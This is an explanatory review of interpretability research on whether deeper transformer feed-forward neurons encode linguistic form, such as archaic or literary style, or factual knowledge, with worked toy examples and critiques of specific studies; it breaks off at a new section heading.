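# Do deeper feed-forward layers in language models handle linguistic form or factual knowledge?

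## What is a feed-forward layer, and what would it mean for one to hold form or knowledge?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward layer then processes each word separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers disagree about what those weights do in the deeper layers, meaning the second half of the stack, nearer the output. Some think the deeper feed-forward layers store abstract concepts and facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Others think they mainly handle wording, grammar and style, and point to units there that respond to literary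 or archaic English.

### From text to prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model does this differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand to several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer cannot erase what earlier layers added, but it can add something that cancels it.

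Attention lets each position draw on the residual streams of earlier positions, but not later ones. At "is" in "The capital of France is", attention can bring in information the model has computed at "France". The feed-forward layer works only on the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by its output matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

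Since the residual stream is a sum, the final score of a token is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a given attention layer, a given feed-forward layer, or a single unit inside a feed-forward layer contributed to the score of " Paris". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this calculation in full.

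### Keys, values and a worked example

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the feed-forward layer, leaving out small constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the incoming vector of d numbers, and K and V are two tables of weights with d numbers in each row. Each row of K and the matching row of V make up one neuron, with the row in K as its key and the row in V as its value. The layer multiplies x by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. In its simplest version, called ReLU, the function f then sets negative totals to zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly it responds at this token. The layer multiplies each value by its neuron's activation, sums the results and adds them to the residual stream. In Geva and colleagues' illustration, one key responds to phrases that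 describe a period of time and end in "a", and the matching value favours the word "while".

In a toy example with invented values, the residual stream has only three numbers and the layer has two neurons. The first number measures how much the text concerns a place, the second how archaic the wording is, and the third how much it has mentioned France. Single numbers in a real residual stream seldom have such clear meanings. At the end of "The capital of France is", the residual stream is x = (3, 0, 2).

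| | Key | Value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 3×1 + 0×0.5 + 2×0 = 3 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 3×0 + 0×(−1) + 2×1 = 2 |

The layer's output is 3×(0.5, 0, 0) + 2×(0, 0, 1) = (1.5, 0, 2), and the residual stream becomes (4.5, 0, 4). In this example, the output matrix has the vector (1, 0, 1) for " Paris" and (1, 0, −1) for " London". The layer therefore raises Paris's score from 5 to 8.5 and lowers London's from 1 to 0.5. Neuron 1 added 1.5 to both scores, so it promotes place names without favouring either city. Neuron 2 added 2 to Paris's score and subtracted 2 from London's.

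Real layers are far wider, usually with 4d neurons. K and V then have 4d² weights each, so the feed-forward layer has 8d² in total, compared with about 4d² for attention. With d = 1,024, the size Geva and colleagues studied, that is roughly 8.4 million weights compared with 4.2 million.

Most newer models use a gated variant, in which each neuron has two reading vectors instead of one key. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 such models, including members of the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The layer multiplies x with each reading vector, passes one of the two results through a function much like ReLU, and multiplies the output by the other result. The resulting activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value from the residual stream. A gated neuron may therefore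 have opposite effects in different sets of texts, and a researcher who looks only at the largest positive activations will miss one of those effects.

### Form, knowledge and the trouble with telling them apart

Linguistic form is how something is said: the choice of words, their endings and order, the register, the historical period, and the language. "Whither goest thou?" and "Where are you going?" differ only in form. Factual knowledge here means an association between things that should hold however the text is worded. For example, the association between Paris and France should hold whether the text reads "The capital of France is", "The French government sits in" or "La capitale de la France est".

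We can check this by comparing which sentences activate a neuron. A neuron for archaic language should respond to "Whither goest thou?" and to an archaic sentence about baking bread, but not to "Where are you going?". A neuron for the French capital should respond to all three wordings about France, but not to text about Japan.

Many neurons could fail both checks, and the toy layer shows one reason. "Whither" means "to what place", so "Whither goest thou?" concerns a place and also has archaic wording. Let x = (2, 3, 0). Neuron 1 now has an activation of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, more than the 3 it had for the capital of France, and neuron 2 drops to zero. Someone who searched old plays for neuron 1's strongest activations would find "whither" and "thou" and might well label it an archaic-language neuron, while someone who used quiz questions would label it a geography neuron. Its value pushes toward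 place names in both cases. Because the activation is a single number, we can't tell from it how much came from the wording and how much from the subject.

A neuron may also serve unrelated purposes. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found many neurons in early layers that respond to large numbers of unrelated word sequences. A model has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so patterns share neurons. One neuron could respond to Elizabethan pronouns and, separately, to European capitals.

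The distinction between form and knowledge does not always hold, as with names. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to French text, which looks like form, but it also responds to French names in text that is not French, so it is unclear whether the neuron represents a language or a country. The same study looked for neurons tied to athletes in particular sports and found that most of them responded to words about the sport in general, while the supposed hockey neuron apparently represented Canada.

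Idioms are hard to classify for a different reason. "Kick the bucket" loses its idiomatic meaning when reworded, so by the definition above it belongs to form, yet a speaker has to learn it as a separate item, much like a fact. Memorised verses are even harder to classify. "Whither goest thou?" appears word for word in the King James Bible, in the Gospel of John, so a model that continues "Whither goest" with "thou" may be matching the pronoun to the verb ending or reciting scripture. Recitation depends on exact wording and so counts as form, but it is not grammar. Experiments with archaic text have to account for recitation, since much of the archaic English available for training is probably scripture and Shakespeare.

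### What activates a neuron, what it writes, and what fails without it

Claims about what a neuron "does" often conflate what activates it, what it writes into the residual stream, and what goes wrong when it is missing. These can differ. For example, a neuron might activate in passages about history but have a value that makes the ending "-ed" more likely. It would count as a topic neuron based on its trigger examples, the pieces of text that activate it most, but as a word-ending neuron based on its value.

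Such mismatches occur in real models. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 29 (counting from 0) that activates when the residual stream already favors words like "today" and "nowadays". The neuron writes "these", apparently because "these days" would also fit. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always activate on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. Those neurons raise the scores of most words that start with a capital letter and lower the scores of most words that don't, but they also raise "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they help write web addresses.

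The most complete single example comes from the 2023 write-up *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, which studies GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 36 layers. Given a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking something, the model assigned " an" a probability of 64%. With a lemon tree instead, it assigned " a" a higher probability than " an". Neuron 892 in layer 31, counting from 0, activates most where " an" comes next, and its value matches the output vector for " an" far better than any other neuron's value does. When the experimenters ran the lemon prompt but set only this neuron to its activation from the apple prompt, they recovered 50% of the gap between " an" and " a". Doing the same for the whole feed-forward layer recovered 49%.

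So the neuron can produce much of the effect by itself, at least on that prompt. Restoring its activation does not show whether the model would fail without it. Several other neurons have values that also point toward " an", and they might compensate for its loss. The neuron is also hard to classify as handling either form or knowledge. Choosing between "a" and "an" is a matter of form, but the choice here depends on the fact that apple trees bear apples.

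### Four ways of testing

The logit lens reads an internal vector as a ranking of next tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It multiplies the residual stream after a middle layer by the output matrix, as if no layers remained. The scores of 5 for Paris and 1 for London in the toy example are such a reading. Researchers also apply the lens to a neuron's value, to see which tokens the neuron promotes. The lens requires no training, but it assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gives nothing intelligible before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, and trains a correction for each layer. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) corrects for the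 same mismatch differently. The longer version of the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) adds that readings may be less accurate for components inside a feed-forward layer than for the residual stream. An unintelligible reading is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. Even when a clear reading shows that the information is present, later layers may not use it.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict some property, such as whether a text is archaic, from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on texts it was not trained on, the vectors contain information that correlates with the property. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, and that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. One safeguard is to train a second probe on scrambled labels and compare the results. The result also depends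 on which texts the probe is trained to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe for politicians, trained on politicians' names against random words, may only have learned to recognise people.

Probes and the logit lens can disagree badly. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) tested how a model represents the number of items in a list. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but the logit lens, applied to the same vectors, gave the right number at best 23.4% of the time. Those vectors were averages over the listed items, which is somewhat artificial, but the lens still reached only 41.6% at the position where the model has to answer. The model represented the count in directions that the output matrix does not pick up.

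Ablation switches off or replaces a component to see what changes. The experimenter can set a neuron's activation to zero, to its average over other texts, or to its value on one other text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting drop in performance as a test of whether the component is necessary. This test can overstate or understate the component's importance. Setting activations to zero may exaggerate the damage by putting the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Later components may also hide the damage by compensating for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. In the toy layer, switching off neuron 2 leaves Paris at 6.5 and London at 2.5, so the answer is still Paris, although the neuron plainly favoured it. The effect of ablation can also depend on the size of the model. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single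 neuron for French, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8% in a model with 70 million weights and by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

Causal tracing corrupts the input and then restores single internal states. The experimenter runs "The capital of France is" normally and saves every state. A second run adds random noise to the vectors for "France", so that "Paris" is no longer the top prediction. Further runs keep the noise but restore one saved state at a time, layer by layer and position by position. If restoring a state brings "Paris" back, that state carried enough of the information the noise had destroyed. A related method, activation patching, swaps states between two intact prompts. Lincroft and colleagues move a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Neither method directly locates the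 weights that hold a fact, because a restored residual stream includes the output of all earlier layers. Restoring only one feed-forward layer's output narrows the location. Causal tracing can also recover only the information that the corruption destroyed, so noise on "France" tests for information about the country. A test for form would have to corrupt something like the ending of "goest" and see which states bring back "thou".

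### What the two views predict

Both views make claims about deeper feed-forward layers that these tests can bear out or contradict.

| Test | If the layers mainly handle form | If they mainly store facts and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger examples | Texts share a register, period or construction, and their subjects vary | Texts share a subject, and their wording varies |
| Logit lens | The layers raise endings, articles and stylistic variants of a word that already leads | The layers raise the answer itself, from well down the ranking |
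| Probes | Facts are already readable before these layers, and details of wording become readable in them | Facts become readable in these layers |
| Ablation | Answers stay correct while agreement, style or fluency suffers | Text stays fluent and the facts go wrong |
| Causal tracing | Restoring these layers' outputs brings back a lost word form, and seldom a lost fact | Restoring them brings back the lost fact |

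Some of these predictions separate the views less well than the table suggests. If a deeper layer raises the score of " Paris", it may be retrieving the fact, or it may be converting an answer already present in earlier layers into a particular English token. Neuron 2 in the toy layer fits either description, since " Paris" already had the highest score before the neuron added anything. The logit lens cannot distinguish the two if the earlier layers represent the answer in coordinates it cannot decode. In that case, a probe on the earlier layers is the better test.

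The word "concept" can also blur the distinction between form and knowledge. A neuron that responds to legal prose fits the knowledge view because legal prose is an abstract category, but it also fits the form view because that category is a register. Both views can be right about individual neurons, since one layer has room for thousands of each kind. The disagreement is about the proportion, which a few striking neurons, such as those that respond to archaic language or geography, cannot establish without a random sample for comparison.

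## Which texts activate neurons in the deeper layers?

The belief that deeper layers handle meaning comes largely from a study of 160 randomly chosen neurons. Geva and colleagues took ten from each layer of a 16-layer model and asked graduate students in natural language processing to read the texts that most activated each neuron. These texts tended to share words in the lower layers and topics in the deeper ones.

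### How the labelling worked

The model had 247 million weights and 65,536 neurons, and was trained only on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Geva and colleagues split this text into sentences and ran the model on every prefix of each one. For instance, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron they sampled, they kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most.

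One student read each neuron's 25 prefixes and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student then labelled each pattern either "shallow", such as a recurring sequence of words, or "semantic", meaning a recurring topic. A neuron could have several patterns, and a prefix could fit more than one. The published examples give an idea of the range:

| Layer (of 16) | Pattern | Label | One trigger example |
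|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Both | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 10 | A "part of" relation | Semantic | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | Semantic | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
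| 16 | TV shows | Semantic | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

The paper prints all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, and 21 of them end with "press". The word sometimes means journalists, sometimes means pushing a button, and once is part of the name of a wrestling move, so the neuron apparently responds to the word regardless of its meaning. The student also marked four prefixes as related to news. Video games also appear in four prefixes, enough to count as a pattern under the three-prefix rule, but the student did not list this pattern, though another reader might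 have. Only one person labelled each neuron, so we can't tell how often two readers would have disagreed.

Geva and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on human judgement. They took 100 random neurons from each layer, 1,600 in all, and the 50 prefixes that activated each neuron most. They then deleted the first token, the last token or a random one and measured how much the activation changed. A neuron that responds to a final "press" should lose most of its activation when that word is deleted, while a neuron for TV shows should keep much of it as long as the rest of the sentence still mentions episodes and seasons. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers.

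This is good evidence that deeper neurons depend less on the latest word, but weaker evidence that they depend on the topic, because a neuron that responds to archaic language would behave the same way. "Whither goest thou" is still archaic without its last word.

### Activated by a topic, writing a word

In the same paper, Geva and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each neuron's value to find the token it promotes most. They then checked whether that token came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose quickly from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time.

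A topic may activate a deeper neuron even when the neuron's value favours one particular word. For example, one neuron in layer 16 has a value that favours "played". One text that activates it describes the cast of a film and continues with "(played", and the same word came next in 16% of the 50 texts that activate the neuron most.

The comparison with chance overstates the match because it treats all tokens as equally likely. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty in English prose, so a value with "the" as its top token would match about 5% of the time by chance. A fairer baseline would account for word frequency. Even the peak rate of 3.5% is only about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. However, an exact match with a single example is a strict test, and a looser measure also improved with depth, as values in the upper layers ranked the next token higher. The near-zero rates in the lower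 layers may only mean that those layers use different coordinates from the output matrix, as Geva and colleagues point out.

They also looked at the 100 values that put the most probability on a single token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 correctly predicted the next token of at least one of their neuron's top 50 trigger examples. The most reliable of the published cases complete stock phrases:

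| Layer (of 16) | Token the value favours | Share of top 50 examples it predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | part | 92% | "owing in large part" |
| 16 | line | 84% | "one ship of the line" |
| 15 | each | 68% | "when bees and wasps resemble each" |
| 13 | extratropical | 4% | "large scale storms such as extratropical" |
| 12 | jail | 4% | "sentenced to twenty days in jail" |

"In large part" depends on its exact wording, so the neuron that completes it handles form, at least on the output side. The two values that favour more specific content words, "extratropical" and "jail", each predicted only two examples out of 50. These few illustrations are not a random sample, but they hardly suggest that the neurons with the clearest outputs are the ones that store facts.

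### What the labels could not capture

The students who labeled the patterns had no category for style. If a neuron responded to archaic language, a student would have called the pattern shallow if its prefixes all ended in "thou", but would have had to call it semantic or leave it out if they had no word in common. The paper describes the upper layers' prefixes as coming from similar contexts without clear surface similarities, which could mean a shared register as easily as a shared subject.

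Even the published semantic examples differ in kind. TV shows are a topic. A time range that breaks off after "until" is closer to a grammatical construction, since the sentences are about subjects as different as tornadoes, road tolls and a building's opening hours. The "part of" relation survives rewording, so it belongs to meaning, but it is neither a topic nor a fact. None of the examples is an association like the one between Paris and France. The finding that deeper layers are "more semantic" therefore doesn't show that they store facts, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do.

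The choice of corpus made neurons for style harder to find. Wikipedia articles are nearly all in one register, so the students would have seen little slang, verse or legal drafting outside quotations. The model was also trained only on Wikipedia, so neurons that distinguish registers would have done little to improve its predictions. Splitting the text into sentences removed the preceding paragraphs, which often make the style or subject clear. A neuron's apparent meaning can also change when researchers search a different corpus.

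The students read only the top 25 prefixes for each neuron, and it is unclear how much these reveal. When Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 other prefixes through the model, typically between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active at once. An average neuron must therefore be active on at least one prefix in ten, which is more than ten million prefixes in WikiText-103.

Reading only a neuron's top activations can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 1, counting from 0, of the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers. The neuron responds to many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors", but in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have thought the neuron responded to just one German word stem.

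That neuron is in an early layer, and it is unclear how common such cases are in later layers. Only ten neurons were sampled per layer, so a single unusual neuron makes up a tenth of its layer's sample. This is too small to show exactly where semantic patterns become more common than shallow ones. The broad contrast between layers 1 to 9 and layers 10 to 16 is more reliable because it compares 90 neurons with 70.

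### Early layers in larger models

Later work strongly supports the claim about the lower layers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. These models use ReLU, so a neuron either is active or outputs zero. The researchers recorded only whether each neuron was active on text from Wikipedia, Reddit, mathematics problems, computer code and other sources.

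Many neurons never became active. In some layers of the largest model, which has 64 layers, over 70% of the neurons stayed at zero across more than 20 million tokens. All the layers with many unused neurons were in the first half of the network, and practically every neuron in the second half was active at some point. Only the 350-million-weight model had no unused neurons. It also applies a rescaling step at a different point from the other models, so a seemingly minor design choice can affect how many neurons go unused.

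Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors among the neurons in the first half that became active. A neuron qualified if at least 95% of its activations were on a set of no more than five tokens and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, each usually covering variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". This is only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons, but the criteria are strict. The results for sequences of two and three tokens were similar.

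Unexpectedly, more than 80% of the detectors lower the score of the word that activates them. For example, a neuron in layer 5 that detects "weather" lowers the score of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word. The model seems to use these detectors to suppress the current word while it prepares the next one.

Other neurons respond to position in the text, regardless of its wording or subject. In the smallest OPT model, which has 12 layers, ten neurons in the second layer are each active only at certain positions, and together they cover every position. Neurons like these fit neither the form view nor the knowledge view, and Voita and colleagues use them to argue that feed-forward layers do more than match patterns in text to likely next words.

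Voita and colleagues searched for token detectors only in the first half of each model, so their study offers much less evidence about the deeper layers. They cite earlier work, including that of Geva and colleagues, for the claim that higher layers deal with semantics. They suggest that the two halves differ because a large model has enough neurons to give some common words their own, but far fewer neurons than there are fine-grained concepts. If that is right, neurons in the deeper layers should often respond to a mixture of things, and their trigger examples should be hard to summarise.

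### Deeper layers in later models

The texts that activate deeper neurons seem to be hard to summarise. In OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2, and the researchers scored it by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI suggested that the method did worse on larger models because their later layers are harder to explain, and Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, also report that the scores fall with depth. If deeper neurons mostly responded to clear topics, GPT-4 should have been able to describe many of them well.

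One response to the problem is to study the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few active units, called features, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are easier to understand than the model's own neurons. They took 50 random neurons and 50 random features from layer 13 of the 26 layers in Google's Gemma-2-2B. One researcher read the ten texts that activated each one most strongly, without knowing which were neurons and which were features.

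| | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 |

For example, a superficial neuron responded to the word "now", and a conceptual one responded to anything connected with the coast. By this measure, features were no easier to understand than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that researchers can trace a model's behaviour through about as few neurons as features, so single neurons remain worth studying.

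The right column matters more here. The students who read Wikipedia sentences found a pattern in every neuron, whereas Ye and colleagues found none in 72% of theirs. The studies differ in model, corpus and rules. The earlier study counted three similar prefixes out of 25 as a pattern, while the later one used an overall judgement. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the earlier study's success came from its generous rule.

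A reader may also find no pattern because what the texts share is their next word. A student who saw only the prefixes could easily have missed what the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large responds to. Gerstner and Schütze give a reason to expect more such neurons near the output. They compared neurons' reading and writing vectors and found that neurons in later layers tend to remove what they detect. The token detectors in OPT also remove what they detect, but they are in early layers and detect the word just read. A late neuron may instead be reacting to a word the model is about to predict.

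Layer 13 is in the exact middle of Gemma-2-2B, so these labels can't show whether meaning increases with depth. Ye and colleagues see a parallel with the older finding in one of their automatic tests, but the result is weak support at best. The test edits one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, and checks whether others, such as its continent, stay the same. The other attributes tended to stay the same more often when the edit was in a later layer. However, at layer 13 the edits changed the intended attribute only about 1% of the time, and an edit that does nothing also leaves the others unchanged.

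Studies of autoencoder features show more clearly that early layers respond to surface patterns than that later layers respond to topics. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found that 91% of the features in GPT-2 Small that respond to a single token are in the first of its 12 layers. In Gemma-2-2B these features are more spread out, and the number found depends heavily on how the autoencoder was trained. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens most often activate features in early layers and pairs of tokens in later ones. The later features therefore respond to more context, but two adjacent tokens are much less than a topic.

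Together, these studies support a shift from single words to wider context in deeper layers, although none repeated the original labelling on every layer of a newer model. They do not establish that this context is usually a topic, or that neurons become steadily more semantic all the way to the output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, the programming language Go and patent documents mainly in the middle layers of the Pythia models. These neurons depend on the whole passage, so they are not shallow, but responding to a language is different from responding to a topic.

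Neurons tied to particular words also appear again in the deeper layers. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts for small groups of neurons that influence predictions together, and then switched the groups off. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers counted from 0, the group that detects the plural "-s" is in layers 0 to 6. Further up, two neurons in layer 29 make the word "fraction" less likely, and six neurons spread over layers 12 to 29 make "each" more likely, but only where the text continues with "each other". The deeper layers also contain groups for multiplication (layers 18 to 21) and for copying a name from earlier in the text (layers 23 to 27), which involve neither style nor stored facts.

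Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, reports that in Qwen3.8-27B, neurons for particular languages, such as English or Chinese, are in the first and last layers, neurons for topics are further in, and neurons for abstract patterns, such as a tipping point, are in the middle. Nordfors was testing his own hypothesis, so others need to check the result. If the result holds, the last layers return to handling linguistic form. The 16-layer model was unlikely to show this because it was trained only on English Wikipedia.

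## Do deeper layers respond to style and archaic language?

Deeper layers respond to style, but so do early ones, including the first. No published study appears to have tested whether deep feed-forward neurons respond to archaic English wording when the subject stays the same. The closest work either measures whole layers or concerns literary style in general.

### Shakespeare and modern English

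Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model*, used 18,395 short passages of Shakespeare, each paired with a modern translation. The two versions of a passage have the same meaning, so they should differ mostly in form. The researchers ran the passages through Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 33 layers by their count, and trained probes on each layer's output.

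Konen and colleagues describe their probe results in most detail for restaurant reviews. From layer 3 onwards, probes could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones with an AUC of at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes on layers 18 to 20 did best. They report similar results for Shakespeare, which suggests that a model can distinguish Shakespearean from modern English within its first few layers.

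They also tried to make the model write like Shakespeare. They subtracted its average activations on the modern passages from its average on the Shakespearean ones, and added the difference to layers 18 to 20 while the model wrote. Asked to define happiness, it described a soul "freed from the bondage of sorrow" that "duly commends itself to the Lord". The wording is old-fashioned, but the answer has also become religious. Similarly, a vector made from restaurant reviews turned an account of family life in 1980 into a description of meals. Even with paired texts, form is hard to extract without some content.

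Konen and colleagues chose layers 18 to 20 because steering worked best there in a small preliminary test. Other layers may also be involved in style, and a later study, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), added its vectors to every layer. Neither experiment separates the effects of the feed-forward layers from those of attention.

### Style neurons in the last layers

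In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) ran Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, on text in pairs of styles, such as formal and informal, or Shakespearean and modern. For each style, they listed the 500 to 10,000 feed-forward neurons with the highest positive activations, then removed any neuron on both lists. The last few layers had far more of the remaining neurons than earlier layers did, and the final layer had the most.

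This is the best direct evidence that style neurons are concentrated near the output, but the method may have produced the pattern. If final-layer neurons have large activations on any text, they will fill both lists, and many will remain after the shared neurons are removed. Comparing each neuron with its own usual activation would avoid this problem. The method also ignores negative activations, which can matter in a gated model like Llama-3. The published layer counts cover only formality and toxicity, and toxicity depends on content as well as style.

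Lai and colleagues then asked the model to rewrite texts in the other style, with the neurons for the original style switched off. A classifier judged how often the result had the intended style:

| Rewriting task | Unmodified model | Original-style neurons off | Neurons off, plus adjusted word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean to modern | 63.8% | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| Modern to Shakespearean | 43.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |

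Switching off neurons made the output less fluent, so the last column adds a step that compares predictions from the last few layers to improve fluency. The neurons evidently affect Shakespearean wording somewhat, although the effect is small in one direction. Three other ways of choosing style neurons scored 54% to 56% on the first task, which is worse than no intervention. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but researchers do not agree on how to find them. One of the other methods chose nearly 95% of the same neurons for Democratic and Republican texts. Lai and colleagues switched off neurons in all layers at once, so their experiment cannot show whether the deep layers were responsible.

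A few deep neurons also seem to respond to register. Arora and colleagues list one in layer 31 (the last layer, counting from 0) whose description mentions grammatical forms in religious or formal Arabic. However, they tested it on Arabic against other languages, which does not show whether it distinguishes formal from informal Arabic.

### Melville and an imitation by GPT-4

The most specific claim about literary English comes from *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025), which compares Melville's 1853 story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" with 14,000 words that GPT-4 wrote in imitation of it. Both texts are in the style of the same period, so the comparison is between Melville's writing and a machine's, and it provides little evidence about archaic versus modern English.

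Enkhbayar cut both texts into chunks of 512 tokens and ran them through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. For each of the 32,768 neurons in layers 16 to 23, he averaged the activation over each chunk. Of these neurons, 27,122 had significantly different activations on the two texts (p < 0.05). He measured the size of each difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between the two averages by the typical spread within each text.

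The result includes 83% of the neurons, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. With 309 chunks, a d of about 0.22 is enough to reach p < 0.05, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect. The two texts also differ in their events, sentence lengths and punctuation, any of which could change a neuron's average. When Enkhbayar read the passages that most activated the top 50 neurons, he found patterns such as short words, commas and conjunctions between clauses, and participial phrases. These are all matters of form, as expected if the form view is right. But the trigger examples are not fully reliable, since one of them, about the clerk Turkey, is not a sentence from Melville's story.

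He then switched off increasing numbers of the top neurons in layer 21 and had the model continue three prompts:

| Neurons switched off | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% worse |
| 2 | Almost none |
| 5 | 8.0% worse |
| 10 | 10.8% better |
| 20 | 14.0% better |
| 50 | 25.7% better (from 0.793 to 0.997) |

Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose may hinder writing it. The style score is too crude to support this. It combines the share of short words, the length of sentences and the number of commas, so a damaged model that produces run-on sentences of short words could score very well. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the score may explain some of the odd results. He had no human readers judge the texts, and he did not switch off 50 random neurons for comparison.

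His other results also fit poorly with the conclusion. The score fell each time he switched off neurons in two, three or four layers at once, with a 20.7% drop for layers 19 to 22. When he amplified the top neurons, words became shorter and commas more frequent, so amplifying these neurons and switching them off could both make the text look more literary by his measures.

Memorisation is another problem. One prompt is the opening of "Bartleby", and the unmodified GPT-2 continued it with Melville's own words, "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men". The model had apparently memorised part of the story, so switching off neurons could have disrupted its recall of the text rather than changed its style.

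The paper's figures also conflict with one another:

- **Depth.** The paper says that layers 0 to 15 discriminate little between the texts, but describes an analysis of layers 16 to 23 only and gives no figures for the others. It justifies this choice by citing Geva and colleagues, who had no label for style.
- **Effect sizes.** The abstract gives a maximum d of 1.4, and the text places it in layer 18. A table gives 3.12, in layer 21.
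- **Strongest neurons.** One table gives maximum values of 2.34 for layer 17 and 2.41 for layer 23. Neurons with those values belong in the paper's list of the 20 strongest, which goes down to 2.15, but the list has none from either layer. It also omits the neuron whose removal did the most damage, although Enkhbayar says he removed only the top ten one by one.
- **Chunks.** A text of 14,000 words has about 19,000 tokens. With the stated overlap of 128 tokens, it would yield about 50 chunks, but the paper reports 156 for Melville. That many would require about 60,000 tokens.

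The overlap may really have been 384 tokens, which would give close to the reported number of chunks. In that case, most of the story's text is repeated across four chunks, and the significance tests count the same sentences several times as if they were independent.

The paper supports only the modest claims that many neurons in the last third of GPT-2 Medium probably have different average activations on Melville and on GPT-4's imitation, and that some seem to respond to punctuation and word length. It provides no usable evidence that activations differ less in earlier layers. Its ablation experiment would need to be repeated with random neurons and human judges before anyone relies on the result.

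### Dialect and archaic words in the first layers

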